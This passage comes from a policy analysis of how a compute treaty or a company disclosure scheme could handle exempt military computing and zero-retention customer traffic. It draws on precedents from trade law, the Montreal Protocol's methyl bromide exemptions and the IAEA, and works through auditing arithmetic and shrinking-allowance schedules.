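If only the inspectorate sees the exact figures, it can tell members whether each country is within its limit and publish nothing else. This is close to the rule for submarine fuel. The complaints about AUKUS show that other governments may not be satisfied with assurances based on information they can't see.

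The inspectorate also has to keep the secret. Its staff would come from member countries, perhaps including the host's main rival, and one leak would expose several years of figures. The inspectorate could limit the damage by keeping locations separate from chip counts and letting few people see both. A host that expects leaks should assume its rival will eventually get anything the host tells the inspectorate.

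#### Random noise

Adding a random number to each report sounds like an ideal compromise. The standard version, the Laplace mechanism, comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without exposing the people behind them. The inspectorate would publish

published share = true share + noise

where the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The width of the curve depends on the size of the program that the host wants to hide, Δ, and on a privacy setting, ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε and its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε.

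To hide a program that uses 2% of a country's computing at ε = 1, the noise would need a scale of 2 percentage points, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8. Any published figure would then be at most 2.7 times as likely with the program as without it, and vice versa. A rival that initially saw a 50% chance that the program existed could become at most 73% confident that it did. In the January example, the published share would also have an 11% chance of being negative, which would be mathematically harmless but awkward to explain.

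Noise that hides a permitted intelligence program would also hide a violation of the same size. In a country with 1,000,000 H100s, 2% is 20,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 12 days. A rival that saw only the published figures could not tell whether those chips were being used for a permitted program or in violation of the treaty.

Repeated reports make the noise less effective. If the inspectorate published a share every two weeks with fresh noise each time, a rival could average a year's 26 reports. The standard deviation would fall from 2.8 points to 2.8/√26, or about 0.55, and a program of 2 points would be easy to see. To keep the original privacy level for the whole year, the inspectorate would, under the simplest accounting, divide ε among the reports. Each report would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 74 points, which would make the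 published percentage meaningless.

The inspectorate could instead choose one random number and add it to every report. The rival could not then find the true exempt share by averaging the reports, but it could find the exact change in that share by subtracting one report from the next. If the number were 2 points and the true share rose from 3% to 4.2%, the published share would rise from 5% to 6.2%, and the rival would know that the exempt share had grown by 1.2 points.

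Noise could still help where a violation would be much larger than the program that needs protection. A rival that worried only about an increase of 20 points, for example, could tolerate an error of 2.8. The limits on training discussed so far would require much greater precision. The inspectorate would also have to learn the true share and add the noise itself, because the host could pick a convenient number.

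### Whose interest should count for most?

A rival has a strong claim to know whether the exempt chips could complete a forbidden run before anyone noticed, and it is unlikely to accept the host's word. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that military AI requires verification by several parties, unlike current AI commitments, which rely on self-verification. But if the rival can trust an upper limit on the number of exempt chips, it doesn't need to know the exact number, their locations or the reasons for each exemption.

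Citizens and legislators may want to know how much their government spends on military AI, and whether that money would be better spent elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics of intelligence secrecy made a similar case for open government, and complained that hiding the budgets of large agencies distorted the rest of the budget. An annual total in dollars would be more useful to the public than a chip count, and probably less useful to an enemy. The total could include salaries, software and rented computing as well as chips, making it hard to work out how large a model the military could train. Rivals could read it too, but the government could wait to publish it until the year had ended.

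The host government has the strongest case for hiding small sites, the purpose of each exemption and short-term changes in use. Disclosing these details can expose an operation or an unknown facility, and a rival would learn little from them about whether the host could break the rule. The case for hiding the total number of exempt chips is weaker, because rivals can already see many large data centers and a limit on exempt chips is hard to trust if nobody outside the host government knows how many there are.

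A fixed quota of exempt chips, set below the safe maximum, could satisfy the rival and address most of the host's concerns, and the host could publish an annual spending total for the public. This would be realistic under a treaty that bans only very large runs, which could allow each country about 30,000 exempt H100s. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the quota would be about 63 chips, which few militaries would consider worth having. They would want to exempt thousands, and a rival would then need evidence of what those chips were doing, however the host reported their number.

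## How can a company account for computing that auditors may not read?

When an AI company promises not to keep a customer's conversations, nobody can later examine what the chips did for that customer, even in a fully monitored data center. The promise comes from a contract rather than a treaty, but it affects compute accounting in much the same way as an exemption for a type of workload.

Dean and Larsen (2026) have to deal with this traffic in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* because they want outsiders to know what AI companies use their chips for. Their plan, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind Plan A), would slow AI development by moving computing out of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, and into safety research and serving customers. Competitors would have little reason to take a company's word that it had done this, so the company would publish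 regular figures and an outside auditor would check them.

### From a log to published shares

The company would first log everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours. For both research jobs and customer requests, the log would record the type of GPU and the time. For a research job, it would also record the owner, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer request, it would also record the account, the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), whether the request feeds into training and, normally, the transcript.

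The company then converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include any computing that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. Running a model in-house to design experiments therefore counts, as does training a new model. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

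Two invented disclosures illustrate the result, one from a company making no effort to slow down and one from a company that has moved its computing to other uses.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
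| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training also counts toward capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

A company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random, with each project's chance proportional to its compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabeled, 30 picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project, although readers would still have to recognize it from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as a financial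 report.

### Traffic with no transcript

Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, with exceptions that vary by provider (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Customers usually have good reasons to want zero retention. OpenAI said in August that it would offer it for its most advanced models to eligible business customers, such as organizations that handle health data or financial records (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*).

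Dean and Larsen's log would record everything about this traffic except the transcript. An auditor could see that an account sent 40 million tokens to a particular model on Tuesday afternoon, but not what the account's owner asked for. Their definition of customer traffic covers any computing that serves customers, readable or not, so it would ordinarily include a hospital's unreadable requests.

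Auditors' lack of access to transcripts matters more now that AI systems do much of the research themselves. Anthropic's Claude models were leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to a Korean summary of the company's figures, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. About 30,000 agents were active at once on a single internal platform. An agent that improves a training method leaves much the same record as a customer's agent that fixes a shopping website, namely an account, a model and a number of tokens. Auditors could usually tell the two apart by reading the transcripts.

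The log also allows zero retention for the company's internal use of its models and for monitoring. Staff may sometimes handle a customer's confidential data, but a company has much less need to keep its own work out of its records, so an auditor should ask for a reason each time internal use is exempted. Monitoring makes the total unreadable compute somewhat larger than what customers account for, because when a classifier screens an unreadable conversation for misuse, nobody can read the classifier's input afterward either.

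### A worked example

Suppose that a company reports 20% of its compute as capabilities work, all of it in jobs that the auditor could read. Another 15% is zero-retention traffic, which the company has counted as serving customers. If the auditor trusts the readable part, then

reported share ≤ true share ≤ reported share + unreadable share

so the true figure is between 20% and 35%. It is 20% if all the unreadable traffic really was for customers, and 35% if it was all secret capabilities work. (If the company had already counted some unreadable traffic as capabilities work, both ends would be lower. With 5 of the 20 points unreadable, the range would be 15% to 30%.)

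A range that wide is nearly useless for enforcing a limit. The auditor can narrow it by checking who sent the traffic, using a sample of accounts. The sample must be random and weighted by GPU-hours, because one large account may use more compute than thousands of small ones. For each sampled account, the auditor checks whether it belongs to a real customer that pays its bills and has no hidden tie to the company.

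Suppose the auditor checks 300 entries, and 240 lead to hospitals, banks and other customers that don't develop AI. The other 60 lead to AI developers, to the company itself or to nobody the auditor can identify. About 80% of the unreadable traffic then has an innocent explanation. That accounts for 12 of the 15 points and narrows the range to between 20% and 23%. With sampling error at the usual 95% confidence level, the upper end is about 23.7%. Checking 1,200 entries would lower that only to about 23.3%, because most of what remains is traffic that the auditor has seen and cannot explain.

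The token counts provide a separate check. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to handle 10 million tokens, or 1.4 hours on one H100 by the conversion used earlier. Serving customers is often less efficient than training, so an entry of 30 hours wouldn't be suspicious, but an entry of 1,000 hours would mean the chips must have spent most of that time on something else.

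This would expose a training run logged as customer traffic, but not a research agent, which really does use the tokens it is charged for. To identify an agent's work, the auditor has only the identity of the account and sometimes the customer's own records, which the customer can keep even if the provider promises to delete the conversation. American companies may soon keep more of these records. Robinson reports that the Justice Department, in a memo of December 3, tells federal prosecutors to consider whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did, and that the memo singles out zero data retention but creates no new legal duty.

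### Is an error of 6% realistic?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then.

If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the company in the example could really be at 26%. To guarantee that it is no higher, the auditor would have to clear at least 9 of the 15 unreadable points, or 60% of that traffic, and make no mistakes elsewhere. The sample of 300 entries leaves 3.7 points unexplained, so there are 2.3 to spare for errors in the readable work and for chips that never appeared in the log. The figure therefore seems attainable for a company whose confidential customers are mostly easy to identify. It looks doubtful for one with 40% of its compute under zero retention, where the same success rate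 would leave 8 points unexplained.

Six percentage points would also be a lot under a strict limit. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027. A company six points over that cap would be using 40% more compute for capabilities than allowed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail."

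The weaknesses Dean and Larsen concede are mostly familiar from other kinds of auditing. Executives may lie, or staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Even if no one lies outright, a company can drift toward labels that make its figures look good. Dean and Larsen would have each report state explicitly that the company is not mislabeling capabilities work or doing it on outside computers, which would at least make lying about it easier to punish.

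### Labeling the traffic before it disappears

Better evidence would have to be collected while the conversation still exists, because methods that depend on stored data fail once that data is deleted. Park's summary lists rerunning the classifier on a random subsample as one requirement for checking Anthropic's compute figures from outside, but nobody can rerun it on conversations that the provider has deleted. The sealed cluster described earlier has the same problem, because the host must keep its data or be able to reproduce it.

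A classifier could instead give each request a single label as it arrives, such as "AI research" or "other", and store only that label. OpenAI has previewed a comparable system for safety, meant to detect patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote. To test the classifier, an auditor could open an ordinary zero-retention account, send some AI research through it, and check how often the labels were correct.

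The auditor would also have to know that the company was running the labeler on all its traffic. Independent firms have begun doing similar checks for customers. The cloud company Vercel now gives an "Audited ZDR" label to AI providers whose promises of zero data retention have passed an outside check, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*. A security firm examines the provider's code and infrastructure, tests how it handles live traffic and publishes the findings. Baseten, Modal and Wafer have started their audits.

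A provider that keeps no conversations can't train its next model on them, so those audits also let the compute auditor exclude this traffic from the 2% that feeds into training. The audits don't show whether the user was a hospital clerk or an AI researcher. Some customers may dislike even a one-word label, and any contract that forbids analyzing their prompts would have to change before the provider could add one.

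If there is no labeler, a regulator could count unreadable traffic as capabilities work until the company showed otherwise. The company in the example would then have to report 35%, and would have a strong incentive to help the auditor identify its customers. But a company with many hospital and bank customers would look worse than one with none.

### Computing outside the log

The log is supposed to cover all the compute a company uses, as well as idle chips. Like any compute accounting, it misses computing that nobody reports, which may include work on another company's chips.

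Lifland (2026), a colleague of Dean and Larsen, points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company might use another company's publicly available models for its own research. The seller would truthfully log the work as serving a customer, and the buyer's own chips would not have been used. With zero retention, the seller also couldn't discover the purpose later. An auditor who saw both companies' accounts could match the payments, which is a good reason to bring all the leading developers into the scheme together. Dean and Larsen also consider limiting their plan to frontier AI companies, in which case smaller developers and governments would not have to log anything.

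The rule being enforced affects how tempting it is for a company to disguise work as computing that auditors may not read. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier paper from August, one way to enforce a temporary pause is to make companies spend all their compute on inference. Under such a rule, passing research jobs off as customer traffic would help a company appear to comply.

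### Other approaches, and what Anthropic has published

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict which models a company may use internally than how much compute it uses for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a version of this restriction in which a company could do AI research only with models at least some months old. They judge compute caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Neither is a neutral judge, since "elifland" is Lifland and "romeo" is Dean.

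Hubinger's approach helps with traffic that auditors can't read, because the log records which model ran even when there is no transcript. An auditor could see at once that a new model had run. But customers would be using the new models too, so the auditor would still have to distinguish customers' use from that of the company's own researchers. Lifland makes this point about delays in internal use generally.

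Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where additional computing for safety research should come from. In this economic model, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It also depends on a clear division between computing for customers and computing for capabilities research, which zero-retention traffic blurs.

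Anthropic has come closest to disclosing shares of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes three measures for the whole industry, including compute allocation, and promises access for independent evaluators. Park reports that in one week of July 2026, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute used for the part of that work that AI was leading.

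The company's filing to go public, in which false statements carry serious penalties, gives a rougher breakdown in dollars. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If R&D took between half and three-quarters of the total, and the July week was typical, safety research received between 3% and 4.5% of Anthropic's compute. That is close to the 4% for research outside capabilities in Dean and Larsen's first example.

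Neither set of figures gives the share of compute that ran under zero retention. A company with a log like the one Dean and Larsen describe could calculate it by adding up the GPU-hours of every entry without a transcript, and could publish the total without revealing anything customers wrote.

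## How are exemptions granted, challenged and narrowed over time?

A compute treaty could let each state decide for itself what to exempt, have the members decide every request, or give the decision to a technical body. The choice matters most after an exemption has been granted, if a rival suspects abuse or better training methods have made the exempt chips more dangerous. Nobody else can end an exemption if the state that holds it makes the decision, but an exemption that the members must renew every year expires unless they act.

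### When a state judges its own security

World trade law contains the best-known self-judged exemption. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, frees governments from their trade obligations on security grounds. Paragraph (a), which *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces, lets a government withhold any information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests." Paragraph (b) lets it take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only in certain situations. The Jean Monnet Program (2025) lists these as matters concerning nuclear materials, trade in arms or supplies for a military, and action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations."

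The words "it considers" seem to leave everything to the government concerned. No World Trade Organization (WTO) panel had to interpret them until Ukraine brought a case against Russia. From January 2016, Ukraine could not send goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across its border with Russia, according to the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia argued that the exception was "totally self-judging", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), and asked the panel only to note that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

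The panel disagreed, but still ruled for Russia. It held that it had to decide objectively whether the situation met the conditions in paragraph (b), and it found that relations between the two countries had been in an emergency since 2014. It let Russia define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith. It then asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that they could not plausibly have been meant to protect those interests. A reviewer applying this test can reject an invented emergency or a measure with no plausible connection to a real one, but it cannot decide whether the measure was necessary.

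Even a limited review needs some means of enforcement. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* observed that the United States and Saudi Arabia were also relying on the self-judging argument and might have to reconsider. The United States did not reconsider when panels ruled in December 2022 that no emergency justified its steel and aluminum tariffs. It rejected the rulings, kept the tariffs and appealed to a WTO appeals body that had no members left because Washington had blocked new appointments.

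A compute treaty that copied paragraph (a) would be close to useless, since most of its obligations would be to provide information. The panel could review Russia's conduct because paragraph (b) lists situations an outsider can check, and paragraph (a) has no such list. Drafters who want a security exception should at least tie it to facts others can observe, such as a declared war, and limit the number of chips it covers.

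They would also have to guard against governments using a military label to exempt commercial computing. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) tried to separate the security interests in the Russian case from the economic considerations behind the restrictions. The same problem would arise if a government exempted a cloud company's newest data center because the army rented a tenth of it.

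### Technical bodies and vetoes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body exempt activities that he or she considers safe, such as the medical and self-driving projects mentioned earlier. Any member of the treaty's Executive Council could veto the decision. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could block an exemption that the other wanted, and no third country would have a vote.

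That could add to any resentment over lighter inspections at sensitive sites. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, which carries notes on a closely related draft, unbalanced decisions about such sites would pose a particular risk. The Brazilian or Indian government might well accept that a naval data center needs special treatment, but object that only two navies can arrange it.

A neutral expert body is a partial answer, because members will find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. But it needs staff who understand AI well enough to judge exemption requests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate would hire from the companies whose exemptions it reviewed, and many of its staff might expect to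 return to them.

### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese deal, leaves most decisions about exemptions to negotiation. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of an agreement. The plan explains in detail how the governments would see all computing and how each could destroy the other's chips if it accepted losing its own, but it has almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement about which uses to permit.

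In an example from the essay's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine and American regulators want a ban, so the dispute reaches the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both sides. In the scenario, work is generally banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

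The critic objects that governments sign agreements partly to escape this kind of contest. The WTO's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce results other than those the balance of power would dictate. Without a dispute procedure, a government that joined Plan A would have few options between protesting to its rival and destroying an important part of both economies. The critic also doubts that the lack of a procedure is an oversight, because any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

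A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. They argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation, even if countries had to improvise case by case.

That defense is weak for exemptions, though it may hold for the plan as a whole. A dispute over a new training method can wait at least a few weeks for a phone call between presidents. Exemptions would produce frequent, smaller disputes about chip counts, renewals and late reports, which no president will handle. If nobody else has the authority to decide them, the exemption holder wins by default.

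Plan A also contains an exemption with no powerful defender. It would let people around the world use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with guaranteed zero data retention. Another 100 million would have only a probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. The fully private share would be about 0.0001% of the total. The critic notes that the plan has elaborate measures to keep governments from leaving the deal, but none to make them respect this privacy. A commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could propose the same deal without the private computing.

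The plan's author answered that the plan would still work with much more private computing. But the commenter's question applies to every scheme for narrowing exemptions. Governments will find it easier to cut an exemption that protects their citizens than one that protects their armies, so a treaty should specify which exemptions shrink first.

### Who can demand an inspection?

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a challenge inspection when a member suspects that an exempt site is breaking the rules, but only if the whole Executive Council agrees. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own site. If it consented, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could still reject individual inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

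The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection much harder to block, but its members have never requested one. Governments hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful patron, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. They would look for it in power-grid data, chip exports, cloud-use patterns and data that companies volunteer.

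At an exempt site, the inspection triggers would have to use information that the exemption leaves visible. A power reading too high for the declared chips could start an inspection, as could a late report or a delivery that does not match the custody records. The thresholds would need to be set carefully to limit false alarms. If one country had 30 exempt sites, each with a meter that gave a false alarm on 1% of days, false alarms alone would trigger about 110 inspections a year, more than five times the draft's limit. A sensible approach would be to ask the site for an explanation by a short deadline, and to inspect only if the answer did not explain the reading.

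Automatic triggers reduce the role of politics but do not remove it, because a government can still refuse to let inspectors in. That refusal is a public breach, however, so other members can respond to it without first proving what happened inside the facility.

### How governments shrank the methyl bromide exemption

One exemption under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shrank almost to nothing. It covered methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, grain and buildings. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing the gas for most purposes from 2005, and developing countries from 2015, but governments could request a critical-use exemption for farmers who had no good substitute.

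The procedure has these steps:

1. The government nominates a use, with the crop, the amount and the reasons why alternatives will not work. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, the treaty's secretariat publishes a summary within ten days.
2. A committee of experts reviews the nomination. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or none, or ask for more information.
3. The treaty's members decide at their annual meeting.
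4. A government that applies again has to report how much it used and how much it has in stock.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, the government that wants an exemption decides for itself whether losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption." Experts then review whether a feasible alternative exists, whether the user has minimized the amount it uses, whether existing stocks would be enough, and whether anyone is working on a replacement. The government bears the burden of proof.

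The amounts below come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except the 2025 amount, which comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | Approved for developed countries (metric tons) | Approved for developing countries (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Phase-out not yet due |
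| 2008 | 6,990 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Phase-out not yet due |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The last 2.85 tons were for one strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where the provincial government accepts no other soil fumigant because of concerns about groundwater. Canada promised not to apply for 2026. The contents of the panel's *Progress Report* (2026) list no volume on critical-use nominations among the panel's 2026 reports, which suggests Canada kept its promise.

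Expert review explains only part of the decline in methyl bromide exemptions. For 2005, governments asked for 18,704 tons and received 86% of that. They then asked for less almost every year, because substitutes improved and the parties expected each request to be smaller than the last. The United States, which had pushed hard for exemptions to protect its growers, received 9,553 tons for 2005 and none after 2016.

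The last few users took much longer. Developed countries' approvals stayed at about 34 tons from 2017 to 2023 because Australia and Canada renewed nearly the same amounts each year. Annual renewal can become a formality if the applicant has a plausible case and the amount is too small to argue about. This could be dangerous in a compute treaty, since an allowance held constant for seven years would permit steadily more capable models.

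The figures also leave out a good deal. Only governments that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, and the expert committee thinks that unreported stocks for restricted uses may amount to about 1,000 tons. American companies held almost 10,000 tons in 2005, more than the entire US exemption for that year, although the rules allow new production only when existing stocks are insufficient. (The committee does point out that private owners may be unwilling or unable to sell.)

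A separate exemption with no end date covers methyl bromide fumigation for quarantine and before shipment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tons in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use approvals for that year. Sri Lanka first appeared to have exceeded its limit for 2024, then corrected its report to show that its methyl bromide was for quarantine. The correction may be accurate, but it illustrates why negotiators should narrow related exemptions together. If a treaty reduced the amount of military computing that was exempt but left an exemption for "government research" open-ended, a ministry could keep much of its military work exempt by relabeling it as research.

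### Old terms that outlive a reform

The IAEA's Small Quantities Protocol, the arrangement for states with very little nuclear material, was harder to narrow because it had no expiry date. Under the original version, such a state did not have to give the agency an initial report on its material. It did not have to report a new nuclear facility until six months before bringing material into it, and the agency could not make routine inspections to check that the state still qualified.

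In September 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the standard text of the small quantities protocol. A state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualifies. States that still qualify must file an initial report, notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and accept inspections. But each existing protocol was an agreement with a particular state, so the Board could only ask those states to accept the new terms.

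In 2020, fifteen years after the reform, 31 states still had the original version, and the agency's head wrote to all of them asking them to amend it or give it up. By 2024, about 20 still had it. Most of these states have hardly any nuclear activity. Saudi Arabia was a more serious case because it kept the old terms until the end of 2024 while building its first research reactor.

The methyl bromide exemptions expired each year, so a government that wanted more had to accept any conditions the members had added since. A state with an old Small Quantities Protocol, however, could keep its original terms by not answering the letter that asked it to change them. Countries could repeat the mistake made with these protocols if they grant early compute exemptions on generous terms and plan to tighten them when better inspection methods arrive.

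### Ending an exemption by default

Where every decision needs consensus, the holder of a permanent exemption can block its removal. A sunset clause avoids this problem by ending the exemption on a set date unless all members agree to renew it. Under the Montreal Protocol, members have almost always reached that consensus. In July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat warned that a contested committee seat might force the first vote in the treaty's 40-year history.

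Two rivals that both hold exemptions may trade renewals, each approving the other's request every year. Publishing the technical body's recommendation beforehand would make this more embarrassing but would not prevent it. The treaty also has to settle what happens if renewal talks run late. If the old terms continue, the holder has an incentive to delay, so the allowance should keep falling during the talks.

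A military exemption could divide the burden of proof as *Decision IX/6* does. The government would decide for itself whether the work was secret and important. It would then have to convince the technical body that the work could not run at a monitored site under managed access, that its already exempt chips were not enough, and that it was helping to develop a check it could accept. A cleared official could address all three points without describing the work.

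The members also need to know how much each holder used. In 2005 the European Union had permission for 4,393 tons of methyl bromide and used 2,530, or 58%. If a holder used a similar share of its exempt chip-hours, the members would have good reason to approve fewer the following year. But a military that expects this may run pointless jobs to protect its allowance, as government departments spend leftover money at the end of a budget year. It might be less likely to do so if a holder that volunteered a cut could later recover part of it by showing a need.

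Delayed disclosure would help with work that is secret only for a time. The devices described earlier could record hashes of the site's data while the work was running. Five years later, the host would open a random sample of the data to the inspectorate, which could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered it. This might discourage misuse of the exemption by officials who expect to still be in office, but it would come too late to stop a dangerous model. Some weapons designs also stay secret for much longer than five years.

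The most attractive time to end an exemption is when a check that protects secrets becomes available, because that removes the main reason for the exemption. *Decision IX/6* similarly requires developing countries to show that they will adopt feasible alternatives as soon as these are confirmed as suitable. Negotiators would have to decide in advance what counts as suitable, because otherwise the exemption's holder could reject every check as too intrusive, or its rival could insist on the first prototype. A better test would be a trial with fixed pass marks, in which one team tries to hide forbidden training runs and another tries to extract secrets. To pass, the check would have to detect the runs and protect the secrets.

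An exemption still needs a fixed final date in case no check passes. Scher and colleagues think chips that could report reliably on their own use, even against a capable state, might take another two to five years to develop, plus time to install. An exemption that lasted until those chips were in place could be short or could outlast the government that signed it.

Emergencies need separate treatment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tons of methyl bromide in an emergency once it notifies the secretariat, and experts review the use afterward. Later review works there because 20 tons is too little to destroy the ozone layer. An emergency allowance of 5,000 H100s for 30 days would permit a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone reviewed it. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a safer allowance would be 600 chips for a week, which would provide less than a fifth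 of that amount.

### Who can change the thresholds?

Training methods improve, so somebody needs the power to change a treaty's thresholds. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that deadline by another three months.

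Six months is fairly quick for legislation, but if computing needs fall to a third each year, they fall by about 42% in that time, and the Commission also needs time to draft the change. The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP, but at that rate, a model that needed that much computing when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would need less than a tenth of it today.

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes. The head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits or the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster if waiting would create a security risk. The body would also test the models that members train legally, to see how capable a model a given amount of computing can now produce, so its head could respond within days if the tests showed a sudden jump.

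After 30 days, however, the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. A country whose own data centers were the reason for the tighter limit could restore the old one by withholding its consent. The draft would be safer if emergency tightening stayed in force until the council agreed to reverse it, and only emergency loosening expired by itself. Members would then have to trust the technical body more, so they might insist on a narrower definition of an emergency or a right to dismiss its head. (The draft already lets the council do the latter.)

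Scher and colleagues also provide for a review conference every three years, open to all members. That interval is reasonable for reviewing the treaty as a whole, but an allowance that was safe at one conference could permit 27 times as much effective training by the next.

### A shrinking allowance of 100,000 chips

A timetable in the treaty avoids having to win that argument every year. Suppose that a country starts with an exempt allowance of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If computing needs fall to a third each year, the allowance has to fall to a third as well:

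allowance after *t* years = 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

The table compares this with an allowance that stays at 100,000. The last column shows how long the fixed allowance would take to train a model as capable as one that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. That is roughly the size of the largest runs of late 2025. The column assumes 50% utilization, as before.

| Years after the start | Shrinking allowance (chips) | Time to train the model on a fixed 100,000 chips |
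|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 116 days |
| 1 | 33,300 | 39 days |
| 2 | 11,100 | 13 days |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4.3 days |
| 4 | 1,230 | 34 hours |
| 5 | 410 | 11 hours |

With the shrinking allowance, the time stays at 116 days. The cuts would have to come monthly, at about 9% each. If they came once a year, the exempt chips would be almost three times as useful just before each cut as just after it. The treaty should also set the allowance in H100-equivalents, because a limit on the number of physical chips would let the holder replace them with faster ones.

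This schedule requires cuts of 67% a year, which is severe by historical standards. Methyl bromide approvals in developed countries fell by an average of about 35% a year between 2005 and 2025.

This schedule also only preserves the treaty's initial level of protection. The safe maximum calculated earlier, about 31,600 chips for a run of this size, shrinks at the same rate as the allowance, so an allowance that starts at 100,000 chips would always be about three times too large. To reach the safe level after two years, the allowance would have to shrink to less than a fifth of its previous size each year. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, no schedule of this kind would help, because 100,000 chips could break the limit within hours.

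The schedule's other weakness is that it assumes a rate of progress. If progress were fivefold a year, then after three annual threefold cuts the holder could train with 4.6 times the effective computing that the treaty intended. If it were only twofold, the holder would have less than a third of the intended amount and a justified complaint. The schedule should therefore set a default rate, which the technical body could adjust once or twice a year based on its own tests. A sudden improvement on the scale of the transformer would also require the emergency power.

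### Will the holder quit or hide the work?

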